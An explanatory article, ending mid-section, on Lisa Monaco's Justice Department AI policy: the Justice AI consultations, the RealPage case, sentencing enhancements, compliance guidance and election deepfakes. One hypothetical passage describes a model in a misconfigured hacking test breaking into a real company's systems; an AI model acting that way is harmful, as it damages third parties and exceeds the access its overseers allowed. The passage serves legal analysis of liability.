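# Lisa Monaco on AI misuse, criminal enforcement and the Justice AI initiative

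## Who is Lisa Monaco, and what was Justice AI?

Lisa Monaco is an American lawyer who served as Deputy Attorney General, the second-ranking official of the US Justice Department, from April 2021 to January 2025. She set much of the department's early policy on artificial intelligence, covering both crimes committed with AI and the use of AI by federal agents and prosecutors. In February 2024 she announced Justice AI, a series of consultations with outside experts to inform that policy. Since 2025 she has been Microsoft's president of global affairs.

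### From Enron to the deputy's office

Monaco was born in Boston in 1968, graduated from the University of Chicago Law School in 1997 and, after a year clerking for a judge, went to work for Attorney General Janet Reno. She then spent six years as a federal prosecutor in Washington. For part of that time she served on the Enron Task Force, which prosecuted the fraud behind the energy company's collapse, and she co-led the trial team against five former executives. Robert Mueller, then FBI director, brought her over as an adviser and later made her his chief of staff. In 2011 she became head of the National Security Division, which handles terrorism and espionage cases, where she created the first nationwide network of prosecutors specializing in cyber threats to national security. From 2013 to 2017 she was President Obama's homeland security adviser and his chief adviser on cybersecurity.

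This experience, very little of which concerned AI, gave her a view of how a large institution copes with a new threat. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*, the text of a speech she gave at Oxford in 2024, Monaco recalled two such changes from the inside: the FBI's turn after September 11 from investigating past crimes to preventing the next attack, and the National Security Division's later turn toward hacking. She presented AI as the next such change, and said the department would again add expertise and adjust its tools.

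The Deputy Attorney General runs the Justice Department from day to day. In 2024 the department had more than 115,000 employees, including the FBI's. Regulations let the deputy use nearly all of the Attorney General's powers, so Monaco could tell federal prosecutors which cases to prioritize, what sentences to seek and how to judge a company's conduct. She could also set rules for the software that agents use. She could not create new crimes, which only Congress can do, or set sentences, which judges do. She had no authority over state and local police, who do most American policing. A successor could also withdraw any order she gave by memo.

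### The Oxford speech

Monaco spoke on 14 February 2024 at an event held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford Martin School's account, *US Deputy Attorney General launches AI criminal justice initiative* (2024), opens with the Justice AI consultations, but she discussed them only near the end. She spent most of the speech arguing about what AI changes for law enforcement and what it does not.

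Monaco began with the familiar point that every new technology is a double-edged sword, and added that AI may be "the sharpest blade yet". As examples of its benefits, she said the Justice Department had used AI to classify opioids and other drugs and trace their source, to sort the more than one million tips that the public sends the FBI each year, and to organize the huge volume of evidence in cases such as the prosecutions over the January 6 attack on the Capitol. These are sorting tasks, and she conceded that the department had only begun to explore what AI could do.

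Monaco's list of dangers was longer. She said AI can amplify existing bias, speed up the making of child sexual abuse material, and give repressive governments better tools for surveillance and disinformation. It also lowers the skill needed to hack and makes the best hackers more dangerous. Elections worried her most, in a year when more than half the world's population could vote. Apart from bias, nearly all of these dangers are AI misuse, meaning a person's deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime or make one worse. Unintended harm from AI systems comes up mainly in passing, when Monaco mentioned the safety tests that President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required of some developers.

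The rest of Monaco's argument depends on her claim that the department should apply existing law to AI. She thought it had been right to do this with the internet, for which some people had initially wanted a whole new body of law. She cited the scholar Yuval Levin, who had recalled a 1996 talk by Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge who also taught at the University of Chicago, where Monaco was then a law student. Easterbrook pointed out that courts had decided many cases about people selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but that collecting those cases into a "Law of the Horse" would teach little. Someone who understands the general law of sales and injuries can apply it to cases about horses. "Price fixing using AI is still price fixing," Monaco told the audience, and she said the same of discrimination and identity theft.

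This approach works well where the law defines a wrong by what happens to the victim, as with identity theft, which is the same crime whatever software the thief used. It works less well where a statute depends on a human act that the software makes unnecessary, and price fixing, one of Monaco's own examples, is close to being such a case. She allowed that the law on AI would develop and said the department would look for new tools where it needed them. She also compared AI to a firearm and announced that prosecutors would seek longer sentences where its misuse made a crime significantly more dangerous. Easterbrook might have seen that policy as a small example of the technology-specific law he criticized.

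### RealPage, a test of the claim

Six months later, on 23 August 2024, the department took the argument to court by suing RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Eight states joined the suit, which was filed in federal court in North Carolina. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on the Justice Department's Lawsuit*, Monaco repeated the Oxford line almost word for word and added, "Training a machine to break the law is still breaking the law."

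In outline, landlords let RealPage collect their unpublished rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage trains models on the pooled data to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a unit and how likely a current one is to renew. When a landlord asks what to charge, RealPage's software combines those predictions with other data, some of it from rival buildings, and returns a price. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the case and its settlement, also describes "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

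The main section of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, forbids *agreements* in restraint of trade, but landlords who use RealPage never have to speak to one another. Prosecutors therefore treated the landlords' contracts with RealPage as the agreements, because each landlord had agreed to share its confidential data and to use a product built on everyone else's. They also had evidence that customers saw it the same way. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme that Harms Millions* quotes one landlord who praised the software for using other subscribers' proprietary data and then said, "That's classic price fixing". The department also accused RealPage of monopolizing the market for such software, of which it held about 80 percent.

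RealPage called the claims "devoid of merit", as Fortune (2024) reported, and accused the department of scapegoating technology that helped competition. Its lawyers later said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The Trump administration continued the case and settled it on 24 November 2025. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation had first drawn attention to the software, reported that RealPage paid no penalty and admitted nothing. Under the settlement, RealPage's program may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and come from leases no longer in force. Its current models may not distinguish between places within the same state. Any limit on price cuts must match the limit on increases, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. A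 judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026).

Opinions of the settlement differ sharply. Gail Slater, then the department's antitrust chief, defended it on X, calling it "as good as any relief we would get" (quoted in Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price*, 2025). A critic in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". RealPage said it had already made or planned the changes, which does not support Slater's defense.

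The result partly confirms Monaco's claim. The Sherman Act, passed in 1890, was enough to bring the case and win real concessions under two very different administrations. But the federal case against RealPage ended without a trial, so no verdict settled whether the software amounted to price fixing. Lawyers also had to devise much of the remedy for this one industry, because the Sherman Act does not distinguish between training a model and running it, or treat rent data as harmless after 12 months. Several cities, including San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, moved to ban such algorithms outright without waiting for existing law to address them.

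In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million between renters and RealPage and many landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). A group of states has argued that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage leaves their own claims alive, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A jury in Washington, D.C., was due to hear that city's suit in March 2027, but the judge has since cancelled the date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

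### What Justice AI produced

At Oxford, Monaco promised six months of meetings with people from civil society, academia, science and industry, some of them foreign, and a report to President Biden by the end of the year. Executive Order 14110 already required the Attorney General to write such a report, on AI in criminal justice, and Justice AI was a way to hear from outsiders first.

Monaco held six roundtables in 2024, roughly on schedule, with police bodies, advocacy groups, AI companies and academic researchers. Subjects included civil rights, cybersecurity, child sexual abuse material, and intimate images made or shared without consent. The Department of Justice's *Update on Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's Justice AI Convenings* describes the sixth, held that summer, at which privacy and consumer groups raised algorithmic discrimination, bulk data collection, biometric privacy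 and the use of AI to target vulnerable people. Monaco had earlier met Eva Maydell and other members of the European Parliament to discuss crime and election interference. She also heard from corporate compliance executives, and that conversation informed the department's guidance on how prosecutors assess companies.

It is hard to say how much the roundtables changed. In its final report, *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), published on 3 December, the Department of Justice credited them alongside four exchanges with civil rights agencies, a round of public comments and a decade of earlier government papers.

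The 77-page report is more concrete than its origins suggest. It defines AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical regression, because most "AI" in courts and police stations was still regression, and it covers four uses.

*Identification and surveillance* includes facial recognition, fingerprint matching and license plate readers. The department cited seven publicly reported mistaken arrests associated with facial recognition, almost all of Black people. *Forensic analysis* includes comparing DNA and tracing seized drugs. A forensic method that is too complex to explain may fail the standards for evidence in court.

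*Predictive policing* means forecasting where crime will happen or who will be involved. Its best-known fault is a feedback loop in which officers patrol a street because the model predicts crime there, record more crime as a result, and those records lead the model to predict more crime on the same street. The department advised agencies to consider filtering out data that reflect police responses to earlier predictions, and to test a model on data from both before and after its deployment. It also wanted outside auditors to examine the models and their source code.

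*Risk assessment* tools estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, and judges use them in decisions on bail and sentencing. The advice here was unusually firm that agencies should not use a tool if the vendor keeps its workings a trade secret or if the agency cannot change the cut-off scores itself. Where possible, the person being scored should know about the tool and have a chance to correct errors in the data.

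Across all four, the Department of Justice recommended testing tools independently in realistic conditions and having a person check every output. It said an AI result should never be the sole basis for a serious decision, such as an arrest or the length of a sentence, and that dropping a tool had to remain an option.

All of this was advice, and the department had no power to make a county sheriff follow it. The department also acknowledged that small agencies might not be able to follow every recommendation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, had asked for stronger ways to make police comply and for bans on emotion recognition and "one-to-many" facial recognition, which searches for one face in a database. EPIC (2024) argued that such systems produce too much racial bias and error in any setting. The department preferred safeguards to bans, and suggested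 that agencies consider a dedicated policy for facial recognition.

### Rules for the department's own AI

Monaco had said at Oxford that the department could not exempt itself, and that it would have to test any AI system rigorously for fairness, accuracy and safety before using it to help identify a suspect or support a sentencing decision. The procedures for this testing came from Executive Order 14110 and from M-24-10, a March 2024 memorandum in which the White House budget office told agencies how to carry out the order.

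The Emerging Technology Board and the Chief AI Officer oversaw the Department of Justice's own use of AI. Monaco announced the board in November 2023, and it grew to include twenty parts of the department, from the FBI to the Office of the Pardon Attorney. Jonathan Mayer became the department's first Chief AI Officer in early 2024 and reported to Monaco. The department's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (October 2024) sets out the procedure. Each division declares its AI uses for a central inventory, and the board checks the list against purchasing and privacy records for omissions. The Chief AI Officer then decides which uses could affect people's rights or safety. Those uses need a written impact assessment and a quantitative test in real conditions. If a use falls short and has no waiver, the officer can block it, or shut it down if it is already running.

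These powers were serious on paper, but the timetable was weak. The department aimed to finish assessing and testing all such uses only in 2025, and expected to need extensions even for that, so most of the work fell after Monaco's departure. Testing was also difficult because most of the department's AI was commercial, and the department generally had no access to the underlying code, models or data. It issued an interim policy on facial recognition in December 2023 and was still working on a final one ten months later.

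In 2024 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, faulted it for having no up-to-date public AI strategy, as FedScoop's *Justice Department OIG calls out lack of an updated public AI strategy* reported. That December, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *DOJ OIG Releases Report on DEA's and FBI's Efforts* (2024) announced an audit of how the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were adopting AI for intelligence work. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* described the findings as "ethical dilemmas" and "regulatory inadequacies". The audit measured the two agencies against a 2023 defense law, though, and did not assess Monaco's wider program. In EPIC's *Overview of EPIC's Comments to DOJ and DHS*, Villegas Bravo (2024) accused the department of a long pattern of abusing surveillance tools and said AI was making it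 worse. A board made up of the department's own divisions would probably not reassure critics who share that view.

### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day Monaco left office, but parts of the framework for government use of AI survived. A 2022 law required agencies to publish their AI inventories, and an earlier law required the budget office to issue guidance on AI in government. In April 2025 that office replaced M-24-10, a memorandum from Monaco's time in office, with M-25-21, which kept chief AI officers, governance boards and inventories. The new memorandum merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories of AI into one, "high-impact", and still calls for testing and an impact assessment before such a system is used.

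The purpose changed more than the structure. The new administration wanted faster adoption and American dominance in AI. It also issued an order on "Preventing Woke AI". The Council on Criminal Justice, a policy research group, explained that this order requires the systems agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order that had led to the December 2024 report was no longer in force, but the Council still recommended the report as a guide, since the technical and civil rights problems it describes do not depend on who is president.

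The department's 2025 inventory listed 315 uses of AI, 31 percent more than a year before, and classed 114 of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. The same article put the total two years earlier at four, but FedScoop's *Department of Justice announces new AI initiative* had counted 15 in February 2024. Whichever figure is right, much of the jump in 2024 was probably due to better counting, since the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* describes that year's list as a significant expansion of the one before.

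Several entries are the kind that the 2024 report treated as risky. The Bureau of Prisons predicts which new inmates will misbehave and assigns security levels accordingly. The federal firearms bureau looks for "atypical" journeys in airline travel data. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that a program nobody understands could now mark anyone as suspicious. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was concerned about the lawyers' tools and asked whether the defense can also use AI to search large amounts of evidence if prosecutors can.

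The US Marshals Service shows how uneven the safeguards are. It uses Clearview AI, a facial recognition service built on billions of images scraped from the internet, but treats a match only as a lead that officers must corroborate, much as the 2024 report advised. It is also considering using Amazon's Rekognition to find duplicate prisoner records. The department classed that project as high-impact but left every risk-management field in its inventory entry blank, which doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, because the system is not yet in use.

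## Should using AI make a crime's punishment heavier?

Monaco thought using AI should make the punishment heavier if it made the crime worse. At Oxford, she compared AI to firearms. American law has long punished crimes more severely when the criminal used a gun, because "guns enhance danger", and she thought AI could also make crimes more dangerous. She said prosecutors would from then on seek stiffer sentences wherever they could for offenses "made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI". If existing sentencing enhancements, which raise a sentence when specified aggravating facts are present, did not cover the harm, the department would ask for better ones.

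Three weeks later she extended the policy to white-collar crime. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice announces new corporate compliance directives for AI* (2024) reported that she was speaking at an American Bar Association conference in San Francisco on 7 March 2024. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Keynote Remarks*, she promised stiffer sentences "for individual and corporate defendants alike" where someone "deliberately misused" AI to make a white-collar crime "significantly more serious". "Serious" fits fraud better than "dangerous", since fraud rarely puts anyone in physical danger. "Deliberately" matters more, because it rules out accidents. She did not define AI in either speech or say how much longer a sentence should be.

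### How a judge arrives at a number

Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines, advisory rules written by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch. The judge begins with a base offense level for the type of crime and adds levels for facts specific to that type, such as the amount stolen. These levels are in Chapter Two of the manual. Chapter Three has adjustments for facts that can arise in almost any case, such as obstructing justice. The judge then looks up the final level and the defendant's criminal record in a table, which gives a range in months. The judge may go above or below that range, but not above the maximum Congress set for the crime.

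A first offender who commits wire fraud and costs the victims $1 million starts at a base level of 7. The loss adds 14 levels, for a total of 21, which carries 37 to 46 months in prison. A two-level enhancement raises the total to 23, or 46 to 57 months, about a quarter more.

These figures hold under the guidelines in force since 1 November 2026. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the loss thresholds for inflation, but a $1 million loss still adds 14 levels and the table of months is unchanged. A timely guilty plea usually removes three levels at this point on the scale, and some defendants with no criminal record get another two off.

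| | No enhancement | Two-level enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted at trial | Level 21: 37–46 months | Level 23: 46–57 months |
| After a timely guilty plea | Level 18: 27–33 months | Level 20: 33–41 months |
| With the first-offender reduction as well | Level 16: 21–27 months | Level 18: 27–33 months |

Two levels is a modest change by the standards of the guidelines. The inflation update alone took two levels off a $600,000 fraud.

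Two existing enhancements could already reach some uses of AI. Each adds two levels.

The first, for *sophisticated means*, applies in fraud and tax cases where the conduct was "especially complex or especially intricate", and money laundering has a similar rule. The standard examples are shell companies and offshore accounts. In a fraud case, the defendant must also have intentionally carried out or caused the complex part. The rule would probably cover a fraudster who ran hundreds of AI-generated identities to hide stolen money, but not one who had a chatbot fix the grammar in a scam email.

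The other is for *special skill*, and it applies to most types of crime. It covers defendants whose expertise significantly helped them commit or hide the crime. The expertise must be something the public lacks, and it usually takes long training, as with lawyers and chemists. Monaco worried that AI lets unskilled people do what once took an expert, but a judge can't punish those people for a special skill they don't have.

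Neither rule is nearly as strong as the main federal gun law. Someone who uses a gun in a bank robbery can face a separate charge with a mandatory minimum of five years, served after the sentence for the robbery. Congress has written no equivalent for AI. Monaco could only tell prosecutors to ask for longer sentences, and judges were free to refuse. Her policy is closer to the two offense levels that judges add when a drug trafficker possesses a weapon.

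### The request for an AI enhancement

On 15 July 2024 the Department of Justice (2024) acted on her promise to seek reform. In its annual letter to the Sentencing Commission, it recommended that the Commission consider a Chapter Three enhancement for defendants who used AI while preparing for a crime, committing it or trying to avoid arrest. It argued that AI can make crimes easier to commit, increase the harm they do and help offenders escape detection. The department was especially concerned about hacking and elections, where the damage can spread well beyond the immediate victims.

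The department said the existing rules were not enough because the sophisticated-means enhancement for fraud leaves out most other crimes and simple uses of AI, and the special-skill enhancement requires a skill. The new enhancement would apply to every type of offense, however simple the use of AI and however little skill it took. The department admitted that AI needed more study, but wanted to "send a valuable early signal" to criminals in the meantime.

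The letter's proposal was much broader than Monaco's policy, which covered only crimes that AI made significantly more dangerous or serious. The proposal depended only on whether the defendant had used AI. Read literally, it would cover a burglar who asked a chatbot for directions to the house. The department did not define AI or say how many levels the enhancement should add. White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, a law firm's note to clients, questioned whether commissioners or courts would accept so broad a rule as "just and proportionate".

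The department may have had a practical reason to avoid a narrow rule. In the same letter, it complained about a two-level enhancement that the Commission had recently added for some sellers of fake pills containing fentanyl. Judges had applied the enhancement to only one defendant in its first two months. Prosecutors would have had similar trouble proving how much more dangerous AI had made a particular crime, even though that added danger would be the justification for a longer sentence.

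### What the Sentencing Commission did

In August 2025 the Commission made sophisticated crime one of its priorities, and that December it proposed a new definition of sophisticated means. The definition would cover committing or hiding a crime in a more complex way than is typical for that kind of crime. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) never mentions artificial intelligence, but it includes the use of "advanced or emerging technologies" as one way to meet the definition. The Commission asked for comments on whether to limit this to use "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users".

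The Commission could either move sophisticated means into Chapter Three as a two-level enhancement for every type of crime, or keep it in the five guidelines that already had a version and update the wording. The Justice Department had asked for a broader Chapter Three rule. Other commenters had complained that judges were applying the existing enhancement to commonplace technology.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission said the change would "clarify" the definition, while Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission's Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* described it as narrowing the enhancement. The reference to everyday users would have narrowed the enhancement, but "more complex than typical" is an easier test to meet than "especially complex", and the Chapter Three option would have applied to many more kinds of crime.

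In *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law firm and policy group, supported the definition's focus on crimes that are larger or harder to detect but objected to its reference to emerging technologies. The foundation argued that if the Commission meant AI, it should say so and explain why AI makes a difference. Otherwise, the foundation warned, a future fraudster might get a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car.

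That objection is persuasive. Scale and concealment are good reasons to punish a fraud more severely, and a judge can assess both without deciding whether a technology is "emerging". Once the definition includes them, the phrase about technology mostly adds uncertainty.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission can publish a proposal with three votes but needs four to adopt one, according to its *Federal Register Notice of Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2025). On 16 April 2026 it unanimously adopted seven amendments, but not the sophisticated-means proposal. It gave no reason in its announcement, which was mostly about simplifying the guidelines (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026). One of the amendments deleted 26 enhancements that no judge had applied in five years, so the Commission was more inclined to remove special rules than to add them. The old definition of sophisticated means remains in force,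 and the guidelines still have no general enhancement for using AI.

### Objections to a heavier sentence

One common objection is that AI is becoming an ordinary tool. If most office workers draft their emails with a chatbot, most fraudsters will too, and an enhancement that applies to nearly all of them raises the standard sentence without separating worse crimes from lesser ones. The guidelines already have enhancements for using a computer in certain sex and drug offenses, though many of those offenders probably could not avoid using one now.

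Monaco's firearm comparison is the best reply. Guns are also common in the United States, and courts punish their use in crime because they can kill, however many people own them. Likewise, a cloned voice that persuades a grandmother to empty her bank account is just as harmful once anyone can make one. The comparison defends Monaco's threshold well, but it does not defend the July 2024 request, which left the threshold out. It also counts against the Commission's idea of limiting the enhancement to uses that are unusual among everyday users, because a dangerous technique would no longer qualify once it became common.

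The comparison with guns has limits, because almost any gun at a robbery creates a risk of death, whereas AI in a fraud might have done anything from correcting the spelling to running the whole scheme. A judge can therefore reasonably presume that a gun made a crime more dangerous, but has to find out what the AI did.

Congress took a different approach in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent. Publishing a digital forgery carries the same maximum sentence as publishing a real image, which is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Equal maximums seem right where the victim suffers much the same humiliation either way.

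Lawyers also found Monaco's policy vague. BakerHostetler's *Federal Prosecutors Will Seek Stiffer Sentences for Misuse of AI* (2024) said the Oxford speech "raised more questions than answers" about how the policy would work in practice. Lawyers at Willkie, another firm, could not tell whether it would change charging or sentencing. There is no obvious way to measure "significantly" or to decide what counts as "AI". If courts used the broad definition in the Justice Department's December 2024 report on criminal justice, a statistical regression run by a fraudster would count as AI.

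Judges already work with loose terms such as "especially complex" and give them meaning case by case, which is the usual reply to concerns about vagueness. A vague instruction to prosecutors also does less harm than a vague rule for judges, because a judge still has to agree to the longer sentence. But most federal cases end in a guilty plea, and a prosecutor's threat to seek extra time can affect the bargain long before a judge considers what the AI contributed.

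Double counting is a more technical problem. Suppose AI lets a fraudster call 10,000 people instead of 100. The fraud will probably cause larger losses, which already raise the sentence, and having more victims can raise it again. An AI enhancement would then punish the fraudster for the same scale a second or third time.

The guidelines have ways to prevent this. When a bank robber receives the separate five-year gun sentence, the judge calculates the robbery sentence without the usual increase for the weapon. The Commission's 2025 proposal similarly barred judges from applying both the special-skill and the new sophisticated-means enhancements based on the same conduct alone. But that safeguard did not cover the loss table, and AI's effect on a fraud is most likely to show up in the losses. An AI enhancement would be easier to justify if it covered only what the other rules miss, such as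 AI that helped the criminal hide.

The last objection is that longer sentences may not deter anyone. Monaco said her approach would "exert deterrence" but offered no evidence. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught matters more to offenders than the length of the sentence, and a scammer working from abroad may expect never to be tried in the United States. A defender of the policy could answer that fraudsters plan ahead more than most criminals do, and that if AI makes them harder to catch, heavier penalties for those who are caught partly make up for that. This is plausible in theory, but two extra levels are a weak substitute for catching more people. The better argument for the policy is that a worse crime deserves more punishment, even if it doesn't deter anyone.

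### What companies have to show

A company cannot go to prison, so for corporate defendants "stiffer sentences" mainly means larger fines. The sophisticated-means enhancement adds two offense levels, which can matter more to a company than to a person. In the $1 million fraud, it adds about a quarter to the prison range but would double a company's starting fine. For crimes committed since 1 November 2026, the guidelines set that fine at $2 million at level 21 and $4 million at level 23.

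The AI enhancement the department requested in July 2024 would have applied only to people, despite Monaco's promise about corporate defendants. The department wanted it in Chapter Three, and judges skip nearly all of that chapter's enhancements when they calculate a company's fine, though they apply those in Chapter Two. The Commission's Chapter Three option would even have removed the enhancement for sophisticated means from corporate fine calculations, unless the Commission had also changed the rules for companies.

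Monaco's policy affected companies more directly through their compliance programs, the systems they use to prevent and detect crime. She told the Bar Association audience that prosecutors assess these programs in every corporate resolution, and that misuse of AI was now among the main risks for a growing number of businesses. She ordered the Criminal Division to add AI to its guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, and the division published the revised version in September 2024.

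Prosecutors using that version ask whether a company has assessed how AI could affect its ability to obey criminal law, and who oversees its use of AI. They ask whether controls limit each tool to its intended purpose, how the company trains its staff, and what standard of human decision-making it uses to judge the AI's work. They also ask how it guards against "deliberate or reckless misuse", including by insiders. A bank that uses AI to flag suspicious payments, for example, should be able to show that someone checks for payments the system misses.

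The answers can affect whether prosecutors charge the company or settle, how large a penalty they seek, and whether they require an outside monitor. They can also matter in court, where a judge multiplies the starting fine according to a culpability score. A company with a score of five faces one to two times the starting fine, or $2 million to $4 million in the example. An effective compliance program can take three points off the score, which lowers the range to between $800,000 and $1.6 million. Companies usually lose that credit if senior managers took part in the crime.

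The Antitrust Division, which prosecutes price fixing, revised its guidance in November 2024. Its prosecutors ask whether a company assesses the antitrust risk of new tools before relying on them, and whether compliance staff understand the tools and help introduce them. The revision specifically covers pricing software like that at issue in the RealPage case. The Department of Justice's *Shaping the Department's Artificial Intelligence Efforts* lists both kinds of review among the achievements of Monaco's office.

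Both documents are lists of questions, and neither sets a passing score. A small firm and a global bank can therefore give different answers, but no company can know in advance whether it has done enough. Neither document has the force of law, and the department can rewrite either without asking Congress.

### When nobody intends the harm

Monaco's sentencing policy depends on someone having chosen to misuse AI, so it does not fit cases where an AI system causes damage that nobody intended. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking ability in what should be a sealed simulation, but a misconfiguration connects the test to the internet. The model, which has been told its targets are simulated, breaks into a real company's systems.

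If a person had broken into those systems on purpose, prosecutors could have charged them with hacking and, under Monaco's policy, sought a longer sentence because of the AI. But federal hacking law generally requires intentional access without permission, and no person intended this break-in. The model itself can't be tried under American law. Prosecutors can seek a longer sentence only if someone is convicted, however much damage the model did.

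The compliance program guidance comes closer to addressing the problem, because prosecutors also ask how a company limits the unintended consequences of its technology. A developer would struggle to answer if it knew its tests had reached real systems and ran them again without checking the connection. But prosecutors ask this only when they are already investigating the company for a crime, and an accident may never lead to an investigation.

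## How did she respond to AI threats from foreign states and to elections?

In May 2024 Monaco told the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco, that AI would help both unskilled criminals and repressive governments, repeating a warning she had given at Oxford. Law360 reported that she called her list of dangers a "parade of horribles" and recalled that President Obama had nicknamed her "Dr. Doom".

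Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher on the same panel, warned against dwelling on catastrophe. She thought some proposed laws focused too much on existential crises and might accidentally criminalize open-source work. Monaco agreed that fears of catastrophe should not distract from harms like bias. Monaco's policies on foreign threats dealt with the near-term problems of election interference, stolen technology and the sale of Americans' personal data.

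### Deepfakes and the right to vote

At Oxford, Monaco described three ways AI could harm an election. People could use it to produce inflammatory posts that radicalize readers and spread harassment. They could impersonate sources that voters trust, using deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person). They could also keep people from voting by spreading falsehoods about the election through chatbots, fake images and cloned voices. Prosecutors have the strongest legal grounds in the last case, because a lie about how or when to vote can break voting-rights law, while the First Amendment protects most inflammatory political speech.

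She said such misuse had already happened in Chicago, New Hampshire and Slovakia, but gave no details. In Chicago, a social media account posing as a news outlet shared fake audio in which Paul Vallas, a 2023 mayoral candidate, seemed to make light of police killings. In Slovakia, a fake recording appeared on 28 September 2023, two days before a national election. In it, the leader of a pro-EU party seemed to discuss how to manipulate the vote. Fact-checkers quickly debunked it, but it kept spreading and the party lost, according to Democracy Technologies. The party's loss does not show that the recording changed the result.

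Monaco again turned first to existing law. At RSA she cited the prosecution of an online influencer who had falsely claimed that people could vote by text message (Rascon, 2024). No AI was involved, but she said it was easy to imagine AI "supercharging" the same scheme. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the conviction of the influencer, Douglass Mackey, because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy.

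She also connected AI to threats against election workers. In 2021 she launched the Election Threats Task Force, a team of prosecutors and FBI agents, to investigate these threats. By its May 2024 meeting, the team had brought 17 prosecutions and won 13 convictions, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2024). These figures cover threats of every kind and don't show how many involved AI. Monaco told the meeting that people making threats increasingly used technology to hide their identities, and called AI the "most disruptive" of these tools.

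### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The calls told them to "save" their vote for November and displayed the phone number of someone prominent in state politics. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording.

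The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, acted first, ruling within weeks that a 1991 law restricting robocalls with "artificial" voices covers AI-generated ones. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, WBUR (2024) reported. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the FCC then fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. That law concerns the false phone number, so the FCC could also have used it if a human had imitated the voice.

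New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but claimed to have meant them as a warning about AI. The defense argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not approved it, and that the recording did not include Biden's name. Biden was also not a declared candidate in New Hampshire. A jury acquitted Kramer on every count in June 2025, as Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

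Monaco's department took part only in a third case, a civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters. In July 2024 its Civil Rights Division filed a statement of interest, a brief from the government in a case to which it is not a party, arguing that the ban on voter intimidation applies to AI robocalls. The plaintiffs won in November 2025. According to the League of Women Voters, the court found violations of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the robocall law and two state laws, and barred Kramer from running similar campaigns anywhere in the country. It also awarded each of the three voters $7,500. But Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge ruled by default and nobody contested the legal theory. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer has refused to pay the voters or the FCC.

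Existing law applied to the deepfake, as Monaco had predicted, and led to one settlement, paid by a company. It was much less effective against the person responsible. The jury seems to have had doubts about the status of an unusual primary, and a new AI law would not necessarily have resolved them.

### Russian operations in 2024

The department had more success against foreign networks, where it could seize property without convicting anyone. On 9 July 2024 it announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts belonging to an AI-assisted Russian "bot farm", a system for creating and running fake accounts in bulk.

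An editor at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organized the software's development. According to the Justice Department, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later set up an organization to use it, with the Kremlin's approval and money. The operators used AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American, and registered each one on X with an email address at one of the two domains they controlled. The accounts posted material such as a video of President Putin justifying the war in Ukraine. Seizing the domains cut off the supply of addresses, and X suspended the remaining accounts.

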